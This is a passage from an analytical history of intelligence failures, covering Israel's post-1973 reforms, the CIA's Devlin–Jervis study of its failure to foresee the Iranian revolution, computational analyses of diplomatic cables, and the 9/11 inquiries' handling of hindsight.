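### A second assessment and a devil's advocate

The commission concluded that leaving all assessment to one organisation had played "a major role" in the failure. It recommended that the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry build up their own research staffs, and that the prime minister have an intelligence adviser. The Foreign Ministry then set up a research department.

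Yadin had proposed much the same in 1963, after reviewing the intelligence services with another official, Zeev Sherf, but the government did not act on their report. Oren presents the commission as Yadin's chance to revive a favourite project. The commission therefore did not derive the remedy purely from what had gone wrong in 1973. The proposal's age does not count against it, though, and shows that someone had seen the danger of a monopoly ten years before the war.

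The events of 1973 give the proposal some support. Zamir told the commission that the Mossad's material pointed to war unless Israeli policy changed greatly, but that the Mossad "was not a forum for assessments". The intelligence officers of the navy and the northern command also thought an attack was coming, but their views did not reach the national leadership. Dayan testified that he had never heard an estimate that differed from Zeira's.

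A second research staff could have brought him such views. It would have been less useful if it had read the same reports and shared the same assumptions, because agreement between two agencies can look like confirmation even when both have made the same mistake. Oren adds that leaders who receive several assessments may still draw the wrong conclusion.

Military intelligence also created a review department, usually known as the devil's advocate, to challenge its own analysts' conclusions. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 book about the department, describes five decades of "ups and downs" in which its influence depended heavily on how much the head of military intelligence trusted it. A unit that always argues the opposite case will usually be wrong, and analysts may learn to ignore it just as commanders learn to ignore false alarms. The book therefore judges the department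 by whether it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence and expose the assumptions behind their conclusions. The same test would have been useful for the meeting of 3 October 1973, where nobody disagreed.

Military intelligence kept its leading role in national assessment, according to the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025). The attack of October 7, 2023 tested all of these reforms.

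## The CIA's study of its failure to foresee the Iranian revolution

The inquiries into Pearl Harbor, the Cuban missiles and the Yom Kippur War all concerned plans that foreign governments had hidden. The Iranian revolution is harder to judge because there was no plan of attack for American spies to steal. Protests against Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, a close American ally, turned deadly in the city of Qom in January 1978. The Shah declared martial law on 8 September, appointed a military government in early November and left the country on 16 January 1979. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric who had been in exile for about 15 years, took power on 11 February.

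In November 1978, before the Shah fell, President Jimmy Carter told his national security team that he was dissatisfied with its political intelligence, according to Ray Takeyh, a historian of Iran. Robert Bowie, who ran the CIA's analytical branch, the National Foreign Assessment Center, then commissioned a study of what had gone wrong. Its main author was Robert Jervis, a political scientist working at the center as a consultant (Byrne (2019), in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*).

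### A narrow question

*Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis mid-1977* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979) covers the period from the summer of 1977 to 7 November 1978. Devlin and Jervis used only information the center had at the time, and asked what its analysts had inferred from it and what they could have inferred.

Devlin and Jervis thought the analysts had obviously failed in the sense that they did not anticipate what happened. The analysts had also failed to recognise scattered information from the summer of 1978 that the Shah was in serious trouble. But neither finding shows that anyone did a bad job. To judge that, Devlin and Jervis asked whether the analysts had ignored or misread events when their readers could legitimately expect better, and they warned that this question had no short answer.

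Devlin and Jervis judged the analysts mildly. Most of the analysts had initially believed that the Shah was strong and his opponents weak and divided, and the reports from Iran were thin and ambiguous. Devlin and Jervis therefore thought the analysts probably could not have realised how dangerous the situation was much before September, and were not surprised that it took them until early November. Better methods would have improved the odds of an earlier warning. Few inquiries give such specific dates, and the dates make this verdict much easier to dispute.

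Accounts differ even on when the intelligence agencies recognized that the Shah might fall. Devlin and Jervis relied on a CIA comment of 9 November that the Shah had substantially reduced his "earlier good chance" of preserving his dynasty. A later CIA panel thought the agencies had not considered until late November that he might fall.

The narrow question was fair to the analysts, but it left out why they had so little information. Byrne notes that Washington had for some time accepted the Shah's demand that American intelligence avoid contact with his opponents. American officials also relied heavily on Savak, the Shah's secret police. An inquiry into the whole agency would have had to start with these reasons for the lack of information.

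### Why the Shah's restraint looked reassuring

The analysts' most important belief was that the Shah would use force if things became really serious. In a draft estimate of 6 September 1978, they wrote that his government could use "as much force as it needs to control violence". The belief was plausible, since he had a large army and had used force before, and most observers outside the US government shared it.

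Devlin and Jervis noticed that almost nothing could have disproved the belief before it was too late. If the Shah did not crush one demonstration, he might still crush the next. His restraint even made the analysts more confident, because they took it to mean that he did not consider the unrest serious.

A rough calculation shows why this reasoning was so persuasive. Imagine an analyst who is 90% sure that the Shah would crush any serious unrest and would ignore anything less. The analyst thinks the latest riots have an even chance of being serious. No crackdown follows, so the riots are serious only if the Shah is unwilling to act:

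P(serious | no crackdown) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

The chance that the riots were serious falls from 50% to 9%, while the chance that the Shah is unwilling to use force rises only from 10% to 18%. The analyst has made no mistake in logic, but is now much less worried about the riots and only slightly more doubtful that the Shah would use force.

The doubt should build up, though. If the same thing happens three more times, the chance that the Shah is unwilling to act rises to 31%, then 47%, then 64%. An analyst who treats each riot as a separate news item, and starts again from 90%, will never notice the change. Devlin and Jervis made much the same point without the arithmetic. They wrote that because the contrary evidence came in bit by bit, analysts could easily miss that events unthinkable a year earlier were now happening. They wanted analysts to make explicit predictions,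 so that the gap between belief and events would show.

The analysts also needed to measure the seriousness of the unrest independently of the Shah's response, for example by the number of cities with riots or the spread of strikes. Without such a measure, their reasoning was circular, because they judged the threat by his restraint and then used that judgment to explain why he was restrained.

Some evidence did point to a crackdown. Byrne describes an embassy report that the Shah had ordered the military to break up future protests and had authorised live ammunition. In September soldiers fired on demonstrators in Jaleh Square in Tehran. The opposition claimed thousands of deaths, but according to a review published by the CIA (2025), the true number was almost certainly far lower. A lull followed in mid-September, and many of the center's analysts came to believe that martial law and freer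 political debate were drawing dissent off the streets. An analyst who expected force to work would have found some confirmation in those weeks.

Some signs available before the outcome suggested that the Shah would not crack down. He had wavered throughout 1978 and had said that his commitment to liberalisation ruled out extensive repression, and the United States was urging him to use as little force as possible. The analysts produced no paper on whether he would crack down. Devlin and Jervis did not blame them for expecting a crackdown, and admitted that even afterwards it was hard to say why there had not been one. But they thought the analysts should have warned readers that evidence against this belief would probably arrive only when the situation was already extremely serious. Anyone could have worked that out in the spring of 1978 by asking what evidence would count against the belief.

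The analysts also expected the opposition to split, which was just as hard to disprove, since a united opposition could always split later. The two beliefs were hard to reconcile, because repression would probably unite the Shah's opponents, and the longer he waited for them to split, the stronger the unrest he would have to repress. A careful colleague reading a draft could have found this contradiction, as well as the one in American estimates of what missiles in Cuba would be worth.

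### The religious opposition

The CIA's *Analysis of NFAC's Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, Mid-1977* (1979) is an earlier release of the same study. Its chapter on religion, by Devlin and Jervis, shows how little information the analysts had. Reporting about Khomeini had virtually stopped in the mid-1960s. Officials had transcribed one of the recorded speeches he was sending into Iran and translated a few opposition leaflets, but they did not know how widely the tapes circulated. The center's senior political analyst considered religion important and had repeatedly asked for more information about it.

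The analysts thought Khomeini opposed modernisation because it was weakening Islam. If they were right, students and the middle class would find him repellent, which would limit his support. Devlin and Jervis thought he was mainly attacking the way the Shah was changing Iran, which had widened the gap between rich and poor. He also presented the Shah as an American puppet. Iranians who wanted a modern country could agree with both complaints.

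Devlin and Jervis acknowledged that this interpretation was partly a product of hindsight. They did not fault the analysts for not holding it in 1978, when the evidence was even more ambiguous, but thought the analysts should have told readers that another interpretation existed.

They were less consistent about nationalism. They regretted that the center's analysts had never mentioned it, but conceded in a footnote that very little about Khomeini's attacks on foreigners had reached officials before about November 1978, when the study period ends. The analysts still had enough evidence to justify a sentence or two. In the one speech the center had, Khomeini accused the Americans of helping to impose the Shah on Iran, and the embassy had often reported that Iranians believed the Americans were behind everything.

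Devlin and Jervis also checked what outsiders had written. The scholar James Bill predicted serious trouble for the Shah in March 1978 but did not mention religion. Two books on Iran completed that year gave the religious opposition no more than two pages each. This suggests that Western observers commonly neglected religion, so the CIA's neglect of it is weak evidence that the agency was incompetent. Such comparisons are rare in inquiries and very useful, because the outsiders had not absorbed the CIA's assumptions.

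The analysts had no such excuse for one error, their explanation of the Qom riots. The riots began after a newspaper printed an insulting attack on Khomeini. The Washington Post reported this on 11 January 1978, and the embassy later mentioned it too, but the analysts kept telling their readers that the rioters were protesting against the Shah's modernisation programme. Devlin and Jervis called the error unsurprising, which seems too kind.

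Byrne thinks the embassy understood more than its reputation suggests. In one telegram, diplomats called Khomeini the "symbolic leader" of the movement and told Washington that Islam was deeply embedded in the lives of most Iranians. But the embassy sent much of its information in low-priority forms that senior officials would not normally see. That would help explain why the White House was surprised, but much less why the analysts were, since their job was to read such reports.

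### Too few analysts, writing too much news

Devlin and Jervis found no case in which the analysts had overlooked a substantial body of data. The analysts were generally gloomier than the embassy. They went wrong by spending their time reporting the latest events. Much of their work went into the National Intelligence Daily, a classified bulletin that carried no more than two longer articles per issue. In mid-September 1978, several items implied that the Shah would fail to win over the moderate clergy. Someone who read them together might have drawn that conclusion, but officials saw them one at a time, and no author stated it.

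In the whole period, the center produced no paper mainly about whether the regime could be overthrown. Devlin and Jervis thought it was "not only hindsight" to say that somebody should have raised the question as the protests grew. Everyone could see the protests growing, and Iran was important enough to the United States to deserve such a paper, even if an agency cannot write one about every government that faces protests.

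Few analysts worked on Iran, and they worked largely alone. They rarely spoke to academics or State Department officials, and the center's political and economic analysts seldom discussed the country with each other in depth. Nobody assessed the political effects of the economic slowdown that the Iranian government had started in mid-1977. The center also had nothing like academic peer review, which many analysts and managers seemed to find threatening.

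As their main remedy, Devlin and Jervis proposed that analysts set out a few alternative explanations, with the evidence for and against each. They conceded that the dominant view is usually correct, or at least closer to the truth than many of its rivals. The case for alternatives, they wrote, "must not rest on the claim that the dominant view was wrong" about Iran. This guards well against outcome bias, because managers would adopt the remedy for its effect on the reasoning. It also means that managers will often commission work with no visible benefit.

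CIA officers replied to the study in writing. Jervis (2010) later published their comments, along with the study and his work on Iraq, in *Why Intelligence Fails*.

### The abandoned estimate

The agencies drafted a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran in 1978 but never issued it. According to the CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran* (1984), a memorandum from its Senior Review Panel, the draft was dated 23 August 1978 and titled "Iran: Continuity Through 1985". The drafters avoided serious speculation about any alternative to the Shah. The board that approved estimates planned to consider the draft on 12 September but never did, and the center officially abandoned it on 1 February 1979, about two weeks after the Shah had left Iran.

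According to Devlin and Jervis, several people wrote separate sections, which were more or less stapled together, and did not challenge one another's ideas. Most of the effort between drafts went into wording changes so subtle that only someone who had seen several versions would notice them.

On 12 September the State Department's intelligence bureau asked for a paper on the short term instead. The center took a week to agree, and the State Department took another ten days to write it. The paper concluded that the Shah no longer seemed to be in immediate danger, but that there was "considerable question" whether he could survive the next 18 to 24 months. He lasted less than four months. Still, a reader who took that conclusion seriously in early October would have started planning for his fall, which is the main purpose of a warning. The center's director decided to replace the paper with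 a shorter estimate, but by the time a draft was ready, at the end of October, it was out of date. Byrne describes a draft, presumably one of the later versions, which allowed that the dynasty might not survive the next several months without major concessions.

It is fair to criticize these delays, since the agencies had agreed that they needed an estimate and then failed to produce one. But finishing sooner probably would not have helped. If the board had approved the August draft on schedule, the government would have had a formal forecast of continuity just as the crisis worsened.

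### The hazards of a single forecast

On 16 December 1983 the Senior Review Panel sent the CIA's director a report on the judgments that had preceded major failures, including the failure to foresee the Iranian revolution. The panel's members included a former ambassador and a retired general, according to the CIA's *Senior Review Panel Review of Estimates* (1984). The panel blamed "single-outcome forecasting", the habit of choosing the most likely outcome and saying little about the others.

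The Iranian record fits that description well. Until November 1978 the estimators considered the Shah's rule ending only through his death or assassination, and even then expected the monarchy to survive. On 27 September Bowie's team told a Senate committee that the Shah "will probably meet the challenge". The talking paper for that briefing did not mention a possible overthrow. The consultants who reviewed the Cuba estimate had recommended giving a rough percentage in such cases.

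The panel also found it strange that the estimators had no medical analysis of the Shah, on whom so much depended. A State Department paper written about two years before his exile described him as "in fine health", but he had cancer, which hardly anyone knew. Faulting the analysts for missing the cancer would be hindsight, but an analyst who predicts that a one-man government will last until 1985 should ask about the ruler's health, whether or not he turns out to be ill.

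The panel had chosen its cases by their outcomes, so its report cannot show that single forecasts do more harm than the alternatives. In 1984 the panel finished a more useful review of 46 estimates from the first halves of 1982 and 1983. It had chosen these by date, so the set could include successes.

### A revolution that surprised the revolutionaries

The sociologist Charles Kurzman went further in defence of the analysts in *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004), arguing that nobody could have foreseen the revolution, including the people who made it. Protesting alone was dangerous and joining a huge crowd was much safer, so people decided whether to go partly by guessing how many others would. Those guesses changed quickly, and people could not reliably predict what they themselves would do.

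If Kurzman is right, better spies would not have helped the CIA forecast the revolution, because the decisive facts did not exist yet. Kent had said something similar about Khrushchev's decision, but he was wrong, because Khrushchev had already decided. The argument works better for Iran, where millions of people were making up their minds over many months. In May 1978 even the Shah was bewildered by the protesters, asking, "Can so many all be crazy?"

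But Kurzman's argument counts just as much against a forecast that the regime would survive. If analysts could not know whether people would revolt, they had no basis for predicting continuity through 1985. The argument excuses the CIA for not predicting the revolution, but not for the confidence of its reassurances. Analysts could also have watched for things short of a revolution, such as whether the Shah's supporters still trusted him to act. The reviewer for the CIA's journal even recommends Kurzman's book as a guide to judging the stability of other authoritarian regimes, although Kurzman argues that revolutions are unpredictable.

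### Counting the cables

Two groups of researchers have since analysed the American diplomatic cables by computer. One group, which included Jervis, published *New evidence and new methods for analyzing the Iranian revolution* (Connelly, Hicks and colleagues, 2021). They tracked the volume of messages to and from American posts in Iran and how positive or negative the wording was. They found that officials in Iran had reported the protests but did not stress how severe the situation was until too late, and that officials in Washington were distracted by other events.

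This fits Byrne's more generous view of the embassy, because a diplomat can describe a protest movement in detail without raising the alarm. The measurements of tone don't depend on the outcome, which makes them better evidence than a few striking cables picked out afterwards. The phrase "too late" relies on hindsight, since an observer in October 1978 could not have known how much time was left.

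*Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures* (Kern, Gustafson and Hansen, 2026) tests what Wirtz has called the "First Law of Intelligence Failure", his claim that signals always precede a failure. It compares State Department cables from before two surprises, the revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, with cables from the quiet years of the mid-1970s. This comparison is close to the check on quiet periods that most inquiries leave out.

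| | Iran | Afghanistan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cables collected | 45,385 | 15,684 |
| Cables excluded | 14,059 | 1,482 |
| Cables left to analyse | 31,326 | 14,202 |
| Period | 1973 to 11 February 1979 | 1973 to 24 December 1979 |

A language model turned each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings had similar numbers. To look for single warnings, Kern and colleagues divided the cables into overlapping 90-day periods and marked those that did not resemble any cluster of cables from the same period. They repeated this with nine combinations of settings and kept only the cables that stood out in at least three. To look for broader patterns, they calculated the average content of the cables in each 30-day period and how widely the cables varied, then searched for abrupt shifts in either.

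Unusual cables were no more common before the crises than in the quiet years, and were slightly more common in the first half of the period. Some from 1978 look ominous now, such as a report that Khomeini was getting weapons from Libya. But other unusual cables covered student protests in 1973 and 1976 that came to nothing. One of the most unusual Afghan cables was about the trade in dried apricots. Many of the unusual Afghan cables from 1979 expressed optimism about Soviet restraint.

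Shifts in the overall content of the cables became somewhat more common as the crises approached, though they were not exceptionally large. The Iranian cables had between four and eight shifts, depending on the settings, and noticeable ones began in late 1977, months before the analysts became worried. But similar shifts in the Afghan cables began in late 1976, about three years before the invasion. Such a shift might prompt an analyst to look at a country again, without showing what to look for.

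The study has serious limits. Kern and colleagues used only diplomatic cables, while analysts also had military and secret reports. They ran no significance tests because nobody can say exactly when a period of success ended and one of failure began, so they cannot show that the small differences they found are more than chance. They also describe the rate of unusual cables both as unequal across the two periods and as roughly constant.

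A deeper problem is that a cable can be diagnostic without being unusual. The method marks a cable as unusual when it differs from others sent at about the same time, so once most of the cables from Tehran concern riots, another alarming report about riots no longer stands out. Kern and colleagues found that the Iranian reporting concentrated on fewer political subjects as the unrest grew, so their method may have counted fewer warnings because the embassy was sending more of them. A test of diagnostic value would need to count some specific sign, such as strikes in the oilfields or clergy leading protests in several cities.

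The results still undercut the claim that a few striking cables from 1978 prove negligence, because a similar search of the 1974 files would probably turn up striking cables too. Kern and colleagues suggest an experiment that would avoid hindsight altogether. One group of analysts would secretly mark incoming reports as signals before anyone knew the outcome, while another group worked without the idea of signals. Researchers would later compare the two groups' judgments.

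## The 9/11 inquiries and the failure to "connect the dots"

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al Qaeda, the Islamist terrorist network led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Almost 3,000 people died. All summer, American intelligence agencies had expected a large al Qaeda attack, probably overseas. Two main inquiries had to judge how much more the agencies could have worked out beforehand.

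### The Joint Inquiry and the 9/11 Commission

The intelligence committees of the House and Senate announced their Joint Inquiry in February 2002 and hired independent investigators to run it, according to the Levin Center (2022). Its charter was to establish what the intelligence agencies "knew or should have known", and it had about a year to do so.

The Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002) found that none of the agencies' intelligence had identified the time, place or specific nature of the attacks. It also found that the agencies had "clearly relevant" information, particularly when considered for its "collective significance". The first finding is a matter of record, but the second is more open to hindsight because it depends on which reports are considered together, and the committees chose those after the attacks.

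The committees left open whether the agencies could have stopped the plot, writing that "no one will ever know what might have happened" if the agencies had drawn more connections (quoted by ABC 17 News). Readers reached very different verdicts. The Nation's *The 9/11 Investigation* concluded that more competent agencies might have prevented the attacks, while Scardaville (2003), in *What the Joint Inquiry into 9/11's Report Says About Today's Needs*, found "no smoking gun".

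The 9/11 Commission, an independent body of ten members, reported in 2004. It could examine presidents, the armed forces and airline security, and government agencies and others gave it more than 2.5 million pages of material, according to its *Notes*. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, chapter 11 of its final report, describes four kinds of failure.

The first failure the 9/11 Commission identified was one of imagination, meaning that nobody had seriously analysed how terrorists might use an airliner as a weapon. But the Commission's own evidence shows that several people had imagined it. In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among bin Laden's options. They thought it unlikely because it would leave the hijackers no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an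 exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic. As at Pearl Harbor, officials had thought of the danger and then stopped treating it as a real possibility.

The Commission made a stronger criticism of how agencies prepared for surprise attacks. During the Cold War, American agencies had developed a routine for avoiding surprise: imagine how an enemy might attack, list the signs that would come first, look for those signs, and prepare defences. The commissioners found no evidence that anyone had regularly applied this routine to al Qaeda, except for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An auditor could have discovered that in 2000, without knowing that the attacks would happen.

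The policy failure was that neither President Clinton nor President Bush acted on a scale that matched the danger. Officials in both administrations thought an invasion of Afghanistan, where al Qaeda was based, was practically inconceivable. Al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before 9/11, so this finding is hard to separate from knowledge of the attacks. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House under both presidents, admitted that his advice to the new Bush administration would not have prevented the attacks even if officials had acted on it at once.

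The failure of capabilities, according to the commissioners, was that the government was using Cold War institutions that did not suit the task. The air defence command, for example, planned only for hijacked planes arriving from abroad. The commissioners also found a failure of management, because nobody made the agencies work together. In December 1998 George Tenet, who ran the CIA and nominally oversaw the other agencies, wrote in a memorandum, "We are at war." The head of the NSA, the signals intelligence agency, thought the memo was meant only for the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

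### The Phoenix memo

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix sent a memo to headquarters and the New York office about a possible "coordinated effort" by bin Laden to send students to American flight schools. He had noticed that an unusual number of people of interest to investigators were attending such schools in Arizona. The headquarters managers he addressed it to did not see the memo until after the attacks, and the New York office did nothing, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*.

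The memo now looks like a prediction of the attacks, but its author was more worried about terrorists planting a bomb on a plane. He also wrote about aviation training in general, including aeronautical engineering.

The FBI had many other leads to review. Gladwell (2003), in *Connecting the Dots*, cites a Senate report that the bureau's counterterrorism division had 68,000 unassigned leads dating back to 1995. He guesses that no more than a few hundred were useful. If 300 were, a lead picked at random had about one chance in 230 of being useful. But the backlog had built up over years, and the FBI should have given an experienced agent's analysis, with four proposals attached, priority over a typical lead.

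The agent wanted the FBI to list the flight schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other agencies, and seek authority to obtain applicants' visa records. The Commission did not believe that this modest amount of work would have uncovered the plot, though it might have made headquarters take the next warning more seriously.

### The arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui

That warning came in mid-August, when the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who was learning to fly a Boeing 747 simulator. He had little knowledge of flying and no plan to become a commercial pilot. He could not plausibly explain the $32,000 in his bank account, and he became agitated when agents asked about his travels near Pakistan. The case agent concluded that he was an extremist preparing an attack connected with his flight training. Immigration officers arrested him for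 overstaying his visa.

The agents then wanted to search his laptop. They doubted they had enough evidence for a criminal warrant, so they sought one under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. For that, they had to show that he was probably working for a foreign power, a term that included terrorist groups. French intelligence linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters decided that this was not enough and never applied to the court.

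A Minneapolis supervisor told headquarters, during an argument about whether his office was exaggerating, that he was trying to stop someone from "taking a plane and crashing into the World Trade Center". This is the most quoted line of the affair, but he had no information about the target. The CIA's cable of 24 August, which described Moussaoui as a possible "suicide hijacker", is better evidence that officials had understood the danger. Tenet had heard about the case the day before, in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but he saw no link to al Qaeda and left it to the FBI.

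Nobody has published a count of similar cases from that summer. The FBI had about 70 full investigations it considered related to bin Laden, and the FAA said that Middle Eastern students at American flight schools were not unusual. Few of those students can have held extremist beliefs, had unexplained money and wanted to learn to fly a 747 despite having no use for the skill, so Moussaoui probably stood out much more than the Phoenix memo did.

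The agents needed one piece of evidence that connected Moussaoui to al Qaeda. Britain supplied it on 13 September, when it learned that he had attended an al Qaeda camp. But the British had just made him a priority because of the attacks, so they probably would not have learned this in August. Investigators could have found out more easily from Ahmed Ressam, who was in custody and cooperating. A customs inspector had caught Ressam in December 1999 with explosives for an attack on Los Angeles airport, and after the 9/11 attacks he recognised Moussaoui from the camps. An agent could have asked Ressam about Moussaoui in August without knowing anything about the plot.

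A search would have been only a first step. Moussaoui had received money from Ramzi Binalshibh, one of the plotters, and the Commission thought following this trail would have needed quick and substantial help from Germany. It also thought publicity about the arrest might have derailed the attack.

### The late watchlisting of two hijackers

In January 2000 the CIA followed several al Qaeda operatives to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. Two of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. According to Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007), by the end of the meeting the agency had al-Mihdhar's photograph, full name and passport number, and knew that he had a US visa. The table shows what happened next, according to the Commission.

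| Date | What officials knew | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2000 | The CIA knows of Mihdhar's visa | It does not put him on the State Department's watchlist or tell the FBI |
| March 2000 | A cable reports that Hazmi flew to Los Angeles in January | Several people at the CIA open it, but nobody acts |
| January 2001 | A source identifies a planner of the bombing of the USS *Cole* in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur | The CIA does not resume the search for Mihdhar |
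| May 2001 | Two CIA officials reread the old cables | Neither checks whether the men are in the United States |
| 11 June 2001 | A CIA analyst who knows of the visa meets the FBI's *Cole* investigators | He does not mention it |
| 21–24 August 2001 | An FBI analyst finds the cable about Hazmi | Both men go on the watchlist |
| 28 August 2001 | The FBI knows that Mihdhar re-entered the country on 4 July | Headquarters asks New York to find him, as a "routine" matter with a 30-day deadline |

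The FBI's New York office gave the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. A more experienced agent from the *Cole* investigation asked to join, but FBI headquarters refused because of "the wall", the rules that separated intelligence from criminal investigations. The Commission found that everyone involved had misunderstood those rules and that the more experienced agent could have taken part.

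Cofer Black, who ran the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, recalled the Kuala Lumpur case as one among many, "considered interesting, but not heavy water yet". That is a fair reason for not assigning a large team to it, but not for failing to send two names to the State Department, which would have taken almost no effort and required no knowledge of the plot. Zegart explains the omission by saying that the CIA had never been in the habit of watchlisting al Qaeda operatives. If so, the failure was routine, and it reflects less on the officers involved than on the agency.

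The Commission thought it unlikely that watchlisting alone would have prevented the attacks. Neither man was a pilot, and al Qaeda had coped when other operatives could not enter the country. If the FBI had found the two men in late August, it could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and their detention might have derailed the plan. The men had used their real names in the United States, but the commissioners thought that investigators who started so late would have needed luck as well as skill to find them. The Joint Inquiry added that both men had been in frequent contact with a long-standing FBI informant in California, at a time when the bureau was not looking for them.

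### The President's briefing of 6 August

On 6 August 2001 the CIA gave President Bush an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". He had asked several times whether any of the summer's threats pointed to the United States, and two of the analysts involved wanted to tell him that the danger there was current and serious.

The item of 6 August 2001 was the 36th on bin Laden or al Qaeda in the President's daily briefing that year, and the first about an attack inside the United States. Each briefing contained six to eight articles, so the President had probably received about a thousand by then. Many more warnings circulated outside the briefings. Clarke testified that warnings of terrorist threats numbered in the tens of thousands, "probably hundreds of thousands". On 24 May alone, officials dealt with reports of plots in Yemen and Italy and of a cell in Canada. Most of the summer's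 reports concerned targets overseas, and the Commission could not say for certain that they were connected to the attacks of 11 September.

The title of the August 6, 2001 article in the President's Daily Brief, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US," is much more alarming than the text. Most of the article covered events from 1997 to 1999, and it gave no date, method or definite target for an attack. It cited an uncorroborated 1998 report of a plan to hijack a plane and exchange hostages for a prisoner. It also mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, including surveillance of federal buildings in New York, but Zegart writes that the people photographing the buildings were Yemeni tourists. The article did not mention the Phoenix memo, the meeting in Malaysia or Mihdhar's visa, so Bush could not have connected them from what he read.

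Bush recalled being heartened that the FBI had 70 investigations under way. He or his staff could have asked what those investigations were, and whether the FBI and the FAA had a plan for an attack in the United States. The Commission found no sign that the White House met to discuss the article. It also found that the domestic agencies had no plan and that nobody had told them to make one. These questions would have been sensible even if al Qaeda had struck in Yemen that autumn instead. Asking them probably would not have led to the hijackers within five weeks, but it might have put more than one agent on the search for Mihdhar.

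### What the Commission did about hindsight

The commissioners opened chapter 11 with a warning about hindsight and quoted Wohlstetter on how signals look clear after the event. They wrote that before judging anyone, they had asked whether insights that seemed apparent in 2004 "would really have been meaningful at the time".

The inquiries often avoided hindsight in their verdicts, saying that the Phoenix memo would not have revealed the plot and that watchlisting would probably not have stopped it. They also reconstructed what people believed before the attacks, noting that no polling organisation had thought terrorism worth a question in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001. Even Clarke, when he asked Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, to imagine the day after an attack, wrote of hundreds of dead, not thousands.

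The caution had much less effect on which evidence they chose. Their list of ten missed "operational opportunities" starts from the hijackers and works backwards, and seven of the ten concern the trail from Kuala Lumpur. They did not include counts of other suspects whose visas the CIA had failed to report, or of other warrant requests that FBI headquarters had refused. They had the power to obtain those records, and the counts would have shown whether the failures on the list were exceptional blunders or normal practice.

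Hindsight also affected one of the Commission's main proposals. The Commission suggested that analysts who had studied aircraft as weapons would soon have realised that terrorists needed a suicidal pilot, and would have watched for suspects taking flying lessons. But an analyst in 2000 would also have had to list warning signs for truck bombs, boats, poisons and much else. Clarke's 1998 exercise involved a stolen Learjet full of explosives, and lessons in flying a large airliner would not have been an obvious sign of that kind of attack.

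The nearest thing to a comparison in the chapter is the alert before the millennium, when the agencies shared far more information and al Qaeda's plots failed. But Zegart points out that Diana Dean, the inspector who stopped Ressam, could not recall anyone telling her to watch for terrorists, and the commissioners themselves concluded that the alert had played no role in his detention. The episode shows that the agencies could share information, but not that sharing it led to Ressam's capture.

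### Dots and numbers

Senator Richard Shelby, vice chairman of the Senate committee, did much to make the phrase "connect the dots" famous. In *September 11 and the Imperative of Reform* (2002), his own views published alongside the Joint Inquiry, he argued that the agencies' most fundamental problem was their inability to connect the dots they had about terrorists' interest in attacking symbolic American targets.

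Gladwell replied that Shelby had found a pattern by selecting from past events. In August 2001, Italian intelligence recorded an al Qaeda operative talking about airplanes and a terrifying surprise attack. Gladwell noted that the operative mentioned no time, place, method or target, and that terrorists had talked for thirty years about doing something dramatic with planes. He also warned about the harm false alarms do. In the week before Pearl Harbor, he wrote, the fleet had checked seven reports of Japanese submarines and found all of them false. That makes the Navy's slow response to the *Ward*'s report easier to understand.

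The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to the metaphor itself in a 2013 essay. In a child's puzzle, all the dots are on one page and carry numbers. In intelligence work, he argued, nobody can number them until after the event. The arithmetic supports him. The FBI's 68,000 leads alone could form about 2.3 billion pairs:

68,000 × 67,999 / 2 ≈ 2.3 billion

No agency could examine them all, and an analyst who tried would find a great many striking coincidences.

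But noise does not excuse every failure of 2001. Linking the Phoenix memo to Moussaoui and to the summer's threat reports was hard because it meant noticing one common theme among thousands in unrelated files. Linking records about one man is much easier, because a clerk can search for his name however many records there are. The Commission found that if anyone had asked the NSA to identify "Nawaf", its analysts would promptly have found his probable surname in their own database. With that name, the State Department would have found his visa.

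Gladwell also defended the rivalry between the CIA and the FBI. He noted that reformers had wanted more central control after Pearl Harbor, more competition after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and central control again after 9/11. He argued that FBI field agents produced the two most perceptive analyses of the summer of 2001 because they did not think like the CIA. This is a good reason to let agencies interpret evidence differently, but it does not justify one agency withholding information about a suspect's visa from the other.

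Richard Posner, a federal judge, reviewed the Commission's report for The New York Times in 2004. He thought the commissioners' account showed how hard it is to act effectively against something that has never happened before, and that their proposals for reorganising intelligence did not follow from it. *The Perils of Shallow Theory* (2005), by Joshua Rovner and Austin Long, made a related criticism of the Commission's case for reform. The commissioners had conceded part of Posner's point, writing that it is hardest to mount a major effort "while a problem still seems minor". This is a much better excuse for not invading Afghanistan or rebuilding air defences than for not sending a name to a watchlist.

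Congress wrote most of the Commission's recommendations into law in 2004, according to the Hoover Institution. By then, critics of the estimates on Iraq's weapons were accusing the agencies of the opposite error, that of seeing a pattern that was not there.

### The 340 recommendations

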